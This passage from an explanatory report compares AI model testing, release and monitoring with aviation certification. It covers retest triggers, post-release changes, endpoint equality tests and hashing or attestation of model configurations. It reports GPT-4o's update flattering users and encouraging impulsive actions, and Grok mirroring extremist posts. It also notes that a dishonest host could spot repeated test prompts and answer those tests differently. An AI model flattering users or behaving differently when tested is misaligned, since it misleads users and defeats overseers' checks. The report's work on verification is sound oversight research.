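Anthropic has had no such number since it rewrote its policy in February 2026. Under version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect from July, it publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. Between reports, it must publish an analysis when it releases a model that it considers "significantly more capable" than every model whose main catastrophic risks it has publicly analysed. A similar rule covers models that Anthropic uses internally, but it is triggered by a significantly greater risk from misalignment or automated research, so it could apply to a change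 in behaviour as well as in ability. Anthropic expects to analyse similar models together and promises to justify the groupings. Such a justification would be the closest equivalent in the three policies to aviation's argument that one test covers several designs.

AISI's estimates of progress give a rough idea of how much models can improve in six months. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of cyber task the best models could reliably complete was doubling every 8 months. At that rate, it would grow by a factor of 2^(6/8), or about 1.7, in six months. By February, AISI had revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, which gives a factor of about 2.4. If a developer had set a safety margin to cover six months of growth at the first rate, growth at the second rate would use it up in about three and a half months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends.

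These estimates compare successive leading models, so they don't directly show how much one model changes between checkpoints. But they suggest that a margin expressed in months can go out of date faster than the reports it is meant to cover. The triggers in all three policies depend on words such as "significant" and "material", and none specifies a maximum acceptable difference or a minimum number of runs. Two careful people at the same company could read AISI's 3 of 10 and 6 of 10 and disagree about whether the newer checkpoint needed a new assessment.

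## Does the product stay as tested after release?

A rule for retesting a model helps only when the developer recognises that the model has changed. A released product can also stop matching the tested one because somebody edits a prompt, moves traffic to other servers or updates the code that picks each next word. Aircraft makers have a similar problem with every aircraft they build and every later improvement. The FAA requires each new aircraft to match the approved design and requires more evidence for some design changes than for others.

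### How the FAA ties each aircraft to the design

A company that holds a type certificate can apply for a production certificate. According to federal regulations reprinted on the website CustomsMobile, the company needs a written quality system that ensures every aircraft conforms to its approved design and is in a condition for safe operation. It has to keep outdated drawings out of use, check what its suppliers deliver, and separate parts that don't conform from those that do. It also has to flight-test each aircraft it produces, unless it exports the aircraft unassembled.

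FAA rules require the company to have procedures for identifying and correcting "quality escapes", which are products or parts that have left its quality system without conforming. The company must also have a process for handling reports of failures in service. If it changes the quality system in a way that may affect conformity, it must notify the FAA immediately.

Each aircraft then gets its own airworthiness certificate. Under the eCFR's *Airworthiness Certificates*, an aircraft built under a production certificate qualifies without further evidence, although the FAA may still inspect it. Without a production certificate, the manufacturer must sign a statement of conformity for each aircraft, and the FAA must inspect the aircraft and find that it conforms. An archived FAA page, *Production Under Type Certificate Only*, describes this as an arrangement for the first six months after the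 design approval, because it takes so much FAA time.

The certificate for an ordinary airliner has no fixed expiry date. It remains in effect as long as the aircraft stays on the US register and mechanics maintain and alter the aircraft according to the rules.

AI products still need checking after release, even though weights can be copied exactly, because a server combines the weights with a compiler, a particular kind of chip and a system that decides which machine handles each request. A server that combines them wrongly is the closest AI equivalent of a quality escape, in which a defective product gets past inspection and reaches the customer.

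### Minor and major changes

Aircraft designs keep changing after approval. The eCFR's *Changes to Type Certificates* defines a minor change as one with "no appreciable effect" on weight, balance, structural strength, reliability, operational characteristics or anything else that affects airworthiness. Every other change is major, apart from special categories for matters such as noise. A new clip for a cabin curtain would normally be minor, and a new engine would be major.

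For a minor change, the company and the FAA can agree on an approval method before the company submits any data. According to the FAA's order, the company must at least record the change in the design data. For a major change, the applicant must submit the new design data and supporting evidence, show that the change and the areas it affects meet the rules, explain how it has shown this, and certify that it has complied. This process is similar to the one for a new design and includes any tests and inspections needed.

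People can disagree about what counts as "no appreciable effect". The FAA drafted guidance on classifying changes in 2009, but the Modification and Replacement Parts Association, a trade group, complained that the draft added uncertainty, according to AIN's *FAA Rewriting AC on Type Design Changes* (2010). A more basic difficulty is that someone has to predict a change's effect to decide how much evidence to collect about it. Boeing got such a prediction badly wrong when it judged internally that the MCAS change made a malfunction no more serious.

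Several rules make it harder for a series of small changes to go unnoticed. When the FAA decides whether a change is significant, it considers the change together with all relevant earlier ones. A significant change must usually meet the latest airworthiness rules, and a change is automatically significant if the assumptions behind the original certification no longer hold. The order also requires a new modification to be compatible with those already approved, and recommends inspecting the result to see whether the individual pieces fit together.

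Anyone seeking approval for a modification that makes an aircraft's published performance data misleading must also correct the data in a supplement to the flight manual. The FAA won't issue the supplemental type certificate, its usual approval for a major modification, until it has approved that supplement. An AI developer that updates a model usually has no comparable duty to correct the scores in its system card.

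### GPT-4o: five updates under one name

OpenAI repeatedly changed GPT-4o's weights without changing its name. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports five major updates to the model in ChatGPT after its launch in May 2024. For each update, OpenAI tested many small adjustments separately, combined them into one model and evaluated that model.

The April 2025 update made the model flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. Among other changes, OpenAI had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In its early assessment, each change had looked beneficial alone, but together they weakened the main signal that had been limiting flattery. The FAA's compatibility rules are meant to catch this kind of interaction. OpenAI tested the combined model but had no pre-release evaluation for flattery.

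Most of the tests OpenAI did run looked good, as did an A/B test that gave the new version to a small group of users. But users' approval is a poor measure of excessive flattery because people often like being flattered. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI put more weight on the users' reaction and released the update, a decision it later called wrong.

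OpenAI finished the rollout on Friday, 25 April, and by Sunday its monitoring and users' feedback had made the problem clear. VentureBeat (2025) also describes widespread user complaints. OpenAI changed the system prompt late Sunday to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

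OpenAI had tested the version it released, so that version would have passed a conformity check. But any earlier results outsiders had for "GPT-4o" were now for a different model. OpenAI didn't proactively announce the change because it expected it to be subtle, and it admits that its release notes gave too little detail. It has since promised to explain even small updates and to treat behaviour problems as reasons to block a launch.

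### Grok: old instructions in new code

xAI's chatbot Grok changed without any new weights. On 7 July 2025, at about 11 p.m. Pacific time, xAI updated code that prepared material for the Grok account on the social network X. According to the company's statement, quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, the update unexpectedly brought back a set of old instructions about how to interpret users' posts. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* explains that they led Grok to mirror the tone and context of posts, including extremist ones. Grok made antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler".

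The update was live for 16 hours. xAI noticed the responses on the morning of 8 July. In its statement, reported in KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025), xAI thanked the X users whose feedback had helped identify the problem. The statement didn't describe any test of the update before it went live.

The weights were the same, so rerunning a test of the bare model would not have revealed the fault. A test of the complete product could also have missed it if the testers had used polite posts, because the fault appeared only when Grok had something extremist to imitate. xAI removed the old code and promised to publish the new system prompt. Publication helps outsiders, but they would also need to know that the running code sends the model that prompt and nothing else.

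### Claude: three faults in the servers

Anthropic runs its Claude models on three kinds of hardware and aims for the same quality on each. In *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), it describes three faults that lowered the quality of some answers in August and September 2025.

The first was a routing error. From 5 August, about 0.8 percent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for a coming version that could read much longer texts. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic among its servers increased the share, which reached 16 percent in the worst hour, on 31 August. Anthropic tends to keep a user on the same server, so some people got poor answers repeatedly while others noticed nothing. About 30 percent of those who used Claude Code in this period had at least one message misrouted.

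In the second case, a wrong setting sometimes gave a high probability to words that didn't belong, so a user who asked a question in English could see Thai or Chinese characters in the answer.

The third fault surfaced when Anthropic repaired an earlier one. A model calculates a probability for each possible next token, and the server then picks one at random from the more probable tokens. In December 2024, Anthropic found that its servers with Google's chips sometimes dropped the most probable token, and it added a workaround. The servers dropped it because some steps used 16-bit numbers and others used 32-bit numbers, so different steps could identify different tokens as the most probable. In late August 2025, Anthropic corrected the mismatch and removed the workaround, which had also been hiding a fault in a fast approximate method for finding the most probable tokens. That method sometimes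 returned completely wrong results. Whether it did could depend on which operations ran before or after it, or on whether an engineer had turned on debugging tools.

Anthropic normally checks such changes with benchmarks, safety evaluations and trials on a small share of traffic. These checks missed the faults, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Users began to complain in early August, but Anthropic didn't open an investigation until late in the month. Its privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read. *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic's log of the incident, shows that the company added Opus 3 to the list of affected models on 12 September, less than an hour before it reported that it was only monitoring its fixes.

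A rough calculation shows why a benchmark could miss the routing error. Suppose the model normally answers 80 percent of 1,000 questions correctly, but only 40 percent when misrouted. If 0.8 percent of requests go astray, the expected score falls by

0.008 × (80 − 40) = 0.32 percentage points

The score's standard error is about 1.3 points, so nobody would notice a fall that small. At 16 percent, the score would fall by 6.4 points, which would be easy to see, but only if the test requests pass through the same routing system as customers' requests. Anthropic has said it will run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems for this reason.

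### Claude Code in 2026

Anthropic had a comparable problem the next spring, this time in the scaffold. Willison (2026), in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, notes that two months of complaints about Claude Code came from three changes Anthropic had made to the software around the models, not from the models themselves.

On 4 March Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium because some users had to wait too long for an answer. The Decoder reports that Anthropic had tested the change and found medium only slightly worse on most tasks. Users disagreed, and Anthropic reversed it on 7 April.

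On 26 March, Anthropic shipped a change meant to delete Claude's older reasoning just once, when a user returned after more than an hour. A bug repeated the deletion at every later turn, so Claude became forgetful and repetitive. The official ARC-AGI-3 scaffold hurt GPT-5.6 Sol's performance in much the same way, by discarding its reasoning after every action.

The third change was an instruction in the system prompt to write less. It made Claude's code worse in combination with other changes to the prompt, and Anthropic withdrew it on 20 April, after four days. Anthropic says that neither its evaluations nor its staff's use of the product reproduced the faults at first.

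Anthropic's employees were running different builds of Claude Code from the public, so staff use was less informative than it should have been (InfoQ, 2026). It was in effect like testing a non-conforming aircraft. The evaluations were also too narrow to detect a quality drop of 3 percent. If that means a fall from 70 to 67 percent of tasks solved, an 80 percent chance of detecting it would require about 2,900 attempts per version when comparing two separate sets of runs. Running both versions on the same tasks would require fewer attempts.

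Stella Laurenzo, an outside developer, analysed 6,852 of her Claude Code session files and found that Claude had shifted from researching a problem first towards editing straight away. InfoQ notes that Anthropic's account closely matches the symptoms she reported but doesn't confirm all her claims. Testing the model through the API would not have shown her the problem, since Anthropic says the API was unaffected.

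Anthropic now plans to have more staff use the exact public builds. It also plans to run a broader set of evaluations for each model whenever it changes the system prompt, so it will no longer assume that such a change is minor in the aviation sense.

### The same weights from different companies

When a developer publishes a model's weights, other companies can run the model on their own servers and sell access to it. They all use the same model name but choose their own serving software, number format and default settings.

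In August 2025, the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis compared hosts of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b on a mathematics competition, running the 30 questions 32 times on each. Several hosts scored 93.3 percent, Microsoft's Azure scored 80 percent, and one company that sells compressed models scored 36.7 percent. A Microsoft engineer explained that Azure was running an older version of the serving software vLLM, which always used medium reasoning effort regardless of what the user requested. Customers could not have fixed this by checking the model's weights, because the fault was in the serving software.

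The FAA's order notes that a company seeking a supplemental type certificate to modify someone else's aircraft rarely has the original design data, and concludes that inspecting the finished modification is all the more important. A company that hosts another developer's model may likewise have the weights but not the developer's serving software or tests, so it makes sense to check the finished service.

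Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, began publishing such checks in September 2025. Its K2 Vendor Verifier sends each host the same 4,000 or so requests, many of which should lead the model to call a tool, such as a search function. It measures how often the host's version calls a tool for requests where Moonshot's own service does, and checks whether each call has the required format.

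*Chasing 100% Accuracy* (2025), a post on the vLLM project's blog, reports a large difference between Kimi K2 on Moonshot's two official services and on vLLM. The official services made 1,286 and 1,301 tool calls, all correctly formatted. On vLLM, the model made 248, of which 30 (12 percent) had format errors. The remaining 218 were about a sixth of the number each official service made.

The faults were in vLLM, not in the weights. The main one was that vLLM left out the marker for the start of the model's turn to answer. It also converted some empty messages into a form that Kimi's template couldn't handle, and it rejected tool calls whose identifiers differed slightly from the expected pattern. After the first repairs, the number of valid calls rose from 218 to 971.

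The two official services differ by only 15 calls, which gives a rough idea of normal variation. But equal totals could hide disagreement about which requests need a tool, so Moonshot also compares the decisions request by request. In a later run, 82 percent of vLLM's tool calls were on requests where Moonshot's service also called a tool, and 85 percent of Moonshot's calls were on requests where vLLM did. Whether this is good depends on how consistently Moonshot's service makes the same decisions when it answers the same requests twice.

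### How to test an endpoint

Moonshot's checks cover one ability. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) proposed a more general test in *Model Equality Testing*. It applies to an endpoint, the network address through which a host sells access to a model. The tester sends prompts to the endpoint and to a trusted copy of the weights, collects several answers from each, and checks whether both sets could have come from the same source.

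Comparing single answers wouldn't work, because a model that picks words at random can answer the same prompt in many ways. The test therefore compares whole distributions, using a quantity called the maximum mean discrepancy. It needs a measure of how similar two texts are, and a simple one counts the positions at which they match. Let E be the average similarity between two answers from the endpoint, R the average between two from the reference copy, and X the average between one of each. The squared discrepancy is

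D = E + R − 2X

If the sources are the same, answers resemble each other equally across and within the sets, so D is close to zero.

Suppose the prompt asks for a colour and similarity is 1 for the same word and 0 otherwise. The reference copy answers "red" half the time and "blue" half the time, so R is 0.5. A faulty endpoint answers "red" 90 percent of the time, so two of its answers match with probability 0.9² + 0.1², or 0.82. One answer from each source matches half the time. Then

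D = 0.82 + 0.5 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.32

A real test has only samples, so D will seldom be exactly zero even for a perfect endpoint. To find out how large D can get by chance, the tester pools the answers to each prompt, splits them at random into two new sets and recalculates D, repeating this many times. If the original D exceeds 95 percent of the shuffled values, the tester declares the endpoint different, with a 5 percent risk of a false alarm.

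With an average of 10 answers per prompt, the test had a median power (the chance of detecting a real difference) of 77.4 percent against a range of alterations, including quantisation and watermarking. It would therefore miss a typical alteration about one time in four. Gao and colleagues tried the test on 31 commercial endpoints for four Llama models in the summer of 2024, and 11 differed from the weights Meta had released. At a 5 percent false-alarm rate, one or two would normally fail even if all 31 served Meta's weights, so chance can't plausibly explain 11 failures.

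But a failed test doesn't show that the endpoint is worse. A host may have added a watermark that hardly affects quality, and with enough samples the test can detect differences too small to matter.

The test also has trouble detecting occasional faults. If only a share s of requests goes to a wrong model, D falls in proportion to s², and the number of samples needed rises roughly in proportion to 1/s². For a fault that affects 16 percent of requests, as in Anthropic's worst hour, the tester needs about 39 times as many samples as for one that affects every request. For a fault that affects 0.8 percent, the tester needs over 15,000 times as many. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) examined hosts that deliberately mix in a cheaper model, and found that tests relying on text alone were weak at detecting such mixing and subtle substitutions.

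### Newer tests

A dishonest host might also recognise a test that repeats each prompt ten times, and answer it with the correct model. Zhu, Ye, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, avoid this by asking the endpoint each question once. The tester generates many answers to the same question with the reference copy, scores every answer, and notes where the endpoint's answer ranks. If the models are the same, all ranks are equally likely, so over 200 questions about 20 of the endpoint's answers should fall in each tenth of the ranking. A cluster at one end suggests a different model.

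Most customers of closed models have no reference copy, but they can compare an endpoint with its own past if they started collecting answers early enough. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer, Taïani and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to do this with the log probabilities that some services return, which indicate the probability the model assigned to each possible next token. These vary slightly between identical requests, so the method averages them over repeated requests and compares the averages from different dates. Each request needs only one token of output. Chauvin and colleagues report that the method can detect a single step of fine-tuning and costs about a thousandth as much as earlier methods.

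A sensitive test is useful only if somebody can interpret its alarms. A daily test with a 5 percent false-alarm rate would raise about 18 false alarms a year for a service that never changed. Setting the rate at 0.1 percent would reduce this to about one every three years, but the test would need more data to catch the same changes. An alarm also doesn't show whether the host has replaced the model or moved it to a new chip.

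The most accurate results need the host's cooperation. In *DiFR* (2025), Karvonen, Reuter, Rinberg and colleagues had the host share the random seed, the number that determines the model's random choices. A checker with the same weights and seed can predict almost every token, so even small deviations stand out. Within 300 tokens, their method separated 4-bit versions from correct ones with an AUC above 0.999, meaning it would rate a random answer from a 4-bit version as more suspicious than a random answer from a correct one over 99.9 percent of the time.

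All these tests check whether the model behind an endpoint matches a reference. None would have prevented the GPT-4o failure, because OpenAI served the model it intended to.

### Fast changes also repair faults

Developers can reasonably object to freezing a product after testing, because a frozen product keeps its faults, and some of them are dangerous. OpenAI was able to reduce GPT-4o's flattery on a Sunday night because it could change the system prompt within hours. If it had needed outside approval first, hundreds of millions of people might have used the faulty version for longer.

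The table shows how long each fault reached users, according to the companies' own dates.

| Change | New weights? | Approximate time before the repair |
|---|---|---|
| Grok's old instructions | No | 16 hours |
| Claude Code, shorter answers | No | 4 days |
| GPT-4o update | Yes | 5 days |
| Claude, wrong characters | No | 8 days |
| Claude, token selection | No | 10 days for Haiku 3.5, 18 for Opus 3 |
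| Claude Code, deleted reasoning | No | 15 days |
| Claude Code, lower reasoning effort | No | 34 days |
| Claude, routing error | No | 42 days on Anthropic's own service |

Subtle failures lasted for weeks, while obvious ones ended quickly. Most of the delay came from noticing and diagnosing the problem, though the routing fix also took 12 days to reach all of Anthropic's own service. The ability to update quickly therefore helps less without good monitoring. Seven of the eight faults involved no new weights, so a policy of testing only when the weights change would have missed them.

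The FAA can also act quickly when it finds an unsafe condition, by issuing an airworthiness directive, a legally binding order to correct it. If the correction requires a design change, the holder of the type certificate must submit the change for approval when the FAA asks, then make the details available to all operators of the aircraft. The same regulation covers non-urgent improvements, so the FAA doesn't freeze designs either.

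Airbus had to correct the software of thousands of aircraft in November 2025. On 30 October, a JetBlue A320 had pitched down without a command from the pilots. Airbus concluded that intense solar radiation could corrupt data in a flight-control computer. On 28 November it told airlines that about 6,000 aircraft might need a correction, and EASA issued an emergency directive requiring it before the next normal flight. For most aircraft, the correction was to reload an earlier version of the software. By 1 December, fewer than 100 still needed it.

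As with the AI faults, the diagnosis took weeks and the repair took days. But once the authorities knew of the danger, the aircraft couldn't carry passengers until mechanics had fixed the fault. Airlines also had records of the software on each aircraft. ChatGPT users, however, kept getting answers from the flattering model during the rollback, and most had no way to tell which version they were using.

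Airbus and OpenAI both went back to an earlier version, which needs much less new evidence than writing a new one. A company can do this only if it has kept the old configuration and knows exactly what it contained. OpenAI's Sunday-night prompt, by contrast, created a combination of weights and instructions that OpenAI had little time to test. It was still a sensible emergency measure, and the rollback replaced it within about two days. A quick patch is harder to justify when it stays in place. Anthropic's workaround of December 2024 stayed for eight months, and removing it exposed the underlying fault.

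## What must AI developers record or prove about the version tested?

Airlines knew which software each A320 carried because aviation law requires them to record it. AI developers have lighter duties. Several laws now require them to report on their models, but a developer could probably satisfy the wording of any of these laws without showing that it tested the version it released.

### The EU's Code of Practice

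The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, such as help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) describes one way to do this. The Code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign it has to show compliance with the Act in some other way. Signing isn't conclusive evidence of compliance. From 2 August 2026, the European Commission can request information, demand access to models or order recalls, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. Developers have another year for models released before August 2025.

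The glossary in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online copy of the part on severe risks, allows one model to have many versions that differ in training, tools or safeguards. For risk assessment, "model" covers all the versions that together create the risk, including the most advanced versions, their counterparts with few or no safeguards, and any version in wide use. A developer therefore can't assess the product with safeguards and ignore the helpful-only version on its own servers.

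Before release, a signatory must send a Model Report to the AI Office, the EU body that supervises these models. Several of the required contents bear on which version the developer tested:

- a description of the versions on sale or about to go on sale, with the differences in their safeguards and risks;
- the system prompt;
- how the developer ran each relevant evaluation, and how the scores compare across versions and settings;
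- at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each of these evaluations;
- a comparison of the risk with safeguards in place and the risk when evaluators draw out everything the model can do;
- the foreseeable conditions under which the argument for the model's safety would no longer hold.

The last item is useful because a developer has to commit itself before it knows which changes it will want to make.

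The Code also requires evaluators to match the skill of the attackers they are worried about and to test the model as it is expected to be used, for example with an equivalent scaffold. One set-up may not meet both requirements, because a thief with stolen weights would remove the safeguards and write new software, while a customer would use the developer's own coding product. A developer may therefore have to test two configurations and report them separately.

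After release, signatories must give independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market and to the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards. This is probably the Code's best provision for identifying which version was tested. An outsider with both versions could measure the safeguards' effect on one model, instead of comparing a product with a checkpoint from several weeks earlier. The duty lapses if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" when compared with one the developer has already assessed.

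However, the Code doesn't require a developer to declare that the evaluated weights are the released weights, to identify either file, or to list the training done between them. A developer could describe a checkpoint as "near-final" and arguably comply. It must keep documentation describing the model, its evaluations and its safeguards for ten years after the model goes on the market, but the Code doesn't require it to keep the tested checkpoint, without which nobody can rerun the test.

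The AI Office receives the Model Report without redactions, except where national security laws require them. The developer has to publish only a summary, and only if that is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. A developer whose public system card is vague may therefore have given the AI Office a precise report.

### When an old assessment may stand in for a new one

Under the Code, a developer must update its Model Report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has "materially undermined" its safety argument. The Code's examples include further post-training, new tools and more computation at the time of use. If the cause is a deliberate change, the developer must finish the new assessment and the updated report before the change reaches the market. The update needs a version number and a log of what changed and why. For its most capable models, a developer must also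 update the report at least every six months, with some exceptions.

This is stricter than the three companies' own policies because it requires reassessment before a change is released. But like the rules on aircraft changes, it depends on somebody suspecting that a change matters. OpenAI expected its April 2025 update to GPT-4o to be subtle, and a company with that expectation would see no grounds for a new report.

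A developer can also rely on an earlier model if the new one counts as similarly safe or safer, which depends on three conditions. The developer must foresee no materially different way for the harm to happen. The new model must score no higher than the old one on light benchmarks of general and dangerous capabilities, apart from a negligible margin of error or a minor increase that adds no material risk. There must also be no known difference in abilities, behaviour or safeguards that could materially raise the risk.

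Small increases could add up if each model served as the reference for the next. If each of ten new versions scored one point higher than the last on a test of weapons knowledge, and the developer dismissed each increase as minor, the score would rise ten points without a full assessment. The Code limits this by requiring the reference model to have completed the full assessment or to have been on the market before the Code appeared in July 2025. The second option allows reference models that never completed that assessment, but a new model that can do no more than one from early 2025 is fairly weak by now.

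The third condition gives less protection because it covers only "known" differences. Narrow training can change a model's behaviour in ways nobody predicted, and the condition doesn't cover those changes if nobody has looked for them.

### American state laws

California's SB 53 is already in force, according to National Law Review. It applies to developers who have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, and it imposes its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. Its stated aim is greater transparency (California Legislature, *California SB 53*, 2025).

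California's frontier AI law requires a developer to publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one, as quoted in Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The law doesn't define "substantially modified", but a large developer must explain in its published safety framework how it decides whether a modification is substantial. Aviation similarly distinguishes minor from major changes, but under the California law the company both writes and applies the definition.

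A large developer's transparency report must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. The safety framework must also cover the use of third-party assessors (Mayer Brown, 2025). Neither requirement obliges the developer to say which checkpoint the assessors had. The Act does forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so a company that knowingly presented an old checkpoint's results as the product's might break the law. But the ban does not cover reasonable statements made in good faith, and a statement based on an honest belief that the last few weeks of training made no difference would often qualify.

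New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, would have required large developers to record their tests in enough detail for a third party to replicate the procedure. That record would have had to identify the version tested, because a third party can't replicate a test without knowing which model was used. The governor and the legislature then agreed to replace much of the text with provisions modelled on California's. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

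Illinois's SB 315 concerns audits. An audit could settle whether the released version was the one tested, which disclosure leaves open, but only if the auditor compares the two configurations. An auditor who checks only whether a company followed its own framework will not catch a mismatch if the framework never mentions checkpoints.

### Reporting standards

Voluntary standards are more specific than the laws. In August 2025, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues published STREAM, a standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations. Under STREAM, developers should report which version they tested and how it relates to the version they launched, which safeguards were active or bypassed, and how the evaluators tried to get the model's best performance. A statement of conformity has the same main items, but it also has a signature.

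OpenAI's account of SecureBio's tests of Astra would meet only part of STREAM's request, because it leaves out how the pre-release checkpoint differed from the released model.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a draft guide to automated benchmark evaluations in January 2026. It covers how to choose a benchmark, run the test and report the results. Its basic principle for reporting is that readers need details of the model and the set-up to judge what conclusions a score supports. The guide is voluntary, and because it is about benchmarks, it suits a set of 1,000 questions better than a trial with seven chemists. The international network of government AI institutes, which has ten members, completed its first guidance on best practice in July 2026, according to AISI.

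There seems to be no published count of how many system cards identify the tested version and how it differs from the released one. The closest available evidence is a pair of comparisons from November 2025. Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) compares eight developers, including OpenAI, Meta and DeepSeek, against the Code's terms for outside evaluation. Future of Life Institute's *Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) makes the same comparison for how hard the evaluators tried, including whether a developer varied the amount of computation in its cyber tests. A developer could do well on both and still have tested a checkpoint different from the one it released.

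### What a hash of the weights proves

A signed description can be wrong, even without the company knowing. Comparing cryptographic hashes would at least show whether two files of weights are the same.

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short, fixed-length number. The common function SHA-256 gives 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. Changing a single bit of the file changes about half the bits of the hash. Aircraft inspectors use checksums similarly, but a simple checksum catches only accidental changes, because anyone can adjust a few bytes to make it match. With SHA-256, finding a second file that matches a given hash would take about 2²⁵⁶ attempts. A dishonest developer who could choose both files would still need about 2¹²⁸ attempts to find a matching pair, far more than all the computers in the world could make.

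Hashing a model's weights takes little computation. A model with a trillion 16-bit weights takes up two terabytes, which one processor core can hash in about 17 minutes at a realistic speed of 2 gigabytes a second. The developer could hash the weights when the test starts, give the evaluators the hash, and hash the weights again on the day of release. The hash reveals nothing useful about the weights.

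Matching hashes prove that the two files are identical, but not that the evaluators' requests reached that file. An evaluator who uses the model over the internet has to take the developer's word for which model is running. Different hashes don't show how much the model's behaviour differs, because the hash changes completely whether the developer saves the same weights in another file format or trains the model for another month.

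A hash of the weights also says nothing about prompts or safeguards, because they are not in the file. When xAI's update restored Grok's old instructions in July 2025, the hash of the weights would have been the same before and after. The developer can deal with this by hashing every component and then hashing the list:

C = H(w ‖ p ‖ s ‖ f ‖ v)

Here w, p, s, f and v are the hashes of the weights, system prompt, safeguards, scaffold and serving settings. The symbol ‖ means joining them end to end, and H is the hash function. If C changes between the test and the release, the list of hashes shows which component changed. For Grok, the changed hash would have been p, or that of whichever component held the code that prepared the prompt.

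A system prompt is short and may be partly known, so an outsider could guess its wording and check each guess against the published hash. Adding a secret random number to the prompt before hashing prevents this. A safeguard is harder to hash if it depends on a customer's history or on a list of suspicious accounts that changes every hour. The developer can hash the program that applies the safeguard, but not all the data the program will use.

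### Attestation and cryptographic proofs

Secure hardware can connect a hash to the computer that actually answers. The technique is called remote attestation, and it works roughly as follows:

1. The chip's manufacturer puts a secret key in the chip and issues a certificate for the matching public key.
2. When the server starts, the hardware hashes the software it loads. That software hashes the weights and the other components.
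3. The evaluator sends a random number.
4. The chip signs the random number together with the hashes.
5. The evaluator checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate and compares the hashes with the expected ones.

The random number stops the developer from replaying an earlier signature. If everything matches, the evaluator knows what was loaded on that machine at that time. A customer could later run the same check on the product and compare the two results.

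Zhu, Yin and colleagues measured Nvidia's H100 chips in 2024 and found that the secure mode slowed typical language-model requests by less than 7 percent, with almost no effect on the largest models. The engineering is a bigger burden than the slowdown, because a product spread over thousands of machines and several kinds of chip needs all of them to support attestation. Anthropic, for example, serves Claude on three kinds of hardware.

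Attestation also depends on the chip's owner being unable to extract its secret key. In October 2025, researchers described TEE.fail, an attack that extracted such keys from fully updated Intel servers using equipment that cost less than $1,000. The attack requires physical access to the machine, which limits the threat from outsiders, but here the company under examination owns the machines. Attestation therefore protects well against honest mistakes but less well against a developer determined to cheat.

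With a cryptographic proof, a verifier doesn't have to trust the hardware. The developer publishes a commitment to the model's weights, which works much like a hash, and runs the model on a test question. It then produces a proof that the committed weights give that answer. A zero-knowledge proof does this without revealing the weights. In 2024, South, Camuto and colleagues applied the idea to whole evaluations, so that a developer can prove a model's score on a benchmark and later prove that the same weights produced an answer for a customer.

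Such proofs take a lot of computation. Sun, Li and Zhang's zkLLM (2024), which was fast for its time, took up to 15 minutes to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion weights. If each proof took 15 minutes and covered 2,048 tokens, a cyberattack run of 100 million tokens, the limit AISI used for Mythos Preview, would need about 49,000 proofs and more than 500 days on one machine. The leading models are much larger than 13 billion weights, so even with a large improvement since 2024, proving long agent tests would be impractical. Proving a sample of short questions may be practical.

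These proofs usually also require the developer to convert the model's arithmetic to whole numbers. The proof then applies to a slightly rounded copy, which may differ slightly from the model customers use.

| Method | What it establishes | What it leaves open | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash of the weights | Two files are identical | Which file answered; prompts, safeguards, scaffold, settings | Minutes of computing |
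| Hash of the full configuration | Which listed components changed | Which configuration answered; safeguards that depend on live data | Keeping the list complete |
| Attestation | What a particular machine had loaded | Physical tampering by the owner; anything outside the secure hardware | Suitable hardware everywhere, and a slowdown of a few percent |
| Cryptographic proof | The committed weights gave this answer | The software around the model, unless the proof covers it too | Very large amounts of computing |

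Like a conformity inspection, all four kinds of evidence identify the model without showing how good it is. Customers without any of this evidence can fall back on statistical tests of the endpoint.

### A statement of conformity for AISI's test of Astra

Evaluators already publish some of the information a conformity statement would contain. After AISI's agents attacked real targets in a cyber test, the institute stressed that the model configurations were not commercially available, according to SecurityBrief UK. Readers therefore know that the tested configurations differed from the commercial ones, but not by how much.

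As an exercise, the table below fills in the fields of an aviation statement for AISI's September 2026 evaluation, in which Astra carried out simulated supply-chain attacks. Neither AISI nor OpenAI has issued such a statement, and the regulations don't require them to.

| Field | Public | Not public, or not confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Specimen | A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra with OpenAI's cyber classifiers off | The checkpoint's identifier, date and hash |
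| Reference design | GPT-6 Astra as released from 3 September 2026, with classifiers, and with monitoring for misaligned behaviour whenever the model uses tools | The hash of the released weights; which product the test stands for |
| Differences | Classifiers off; an automated reply in place of a human supervisor | Any training after the checkpoint; whether the monitoring was on |
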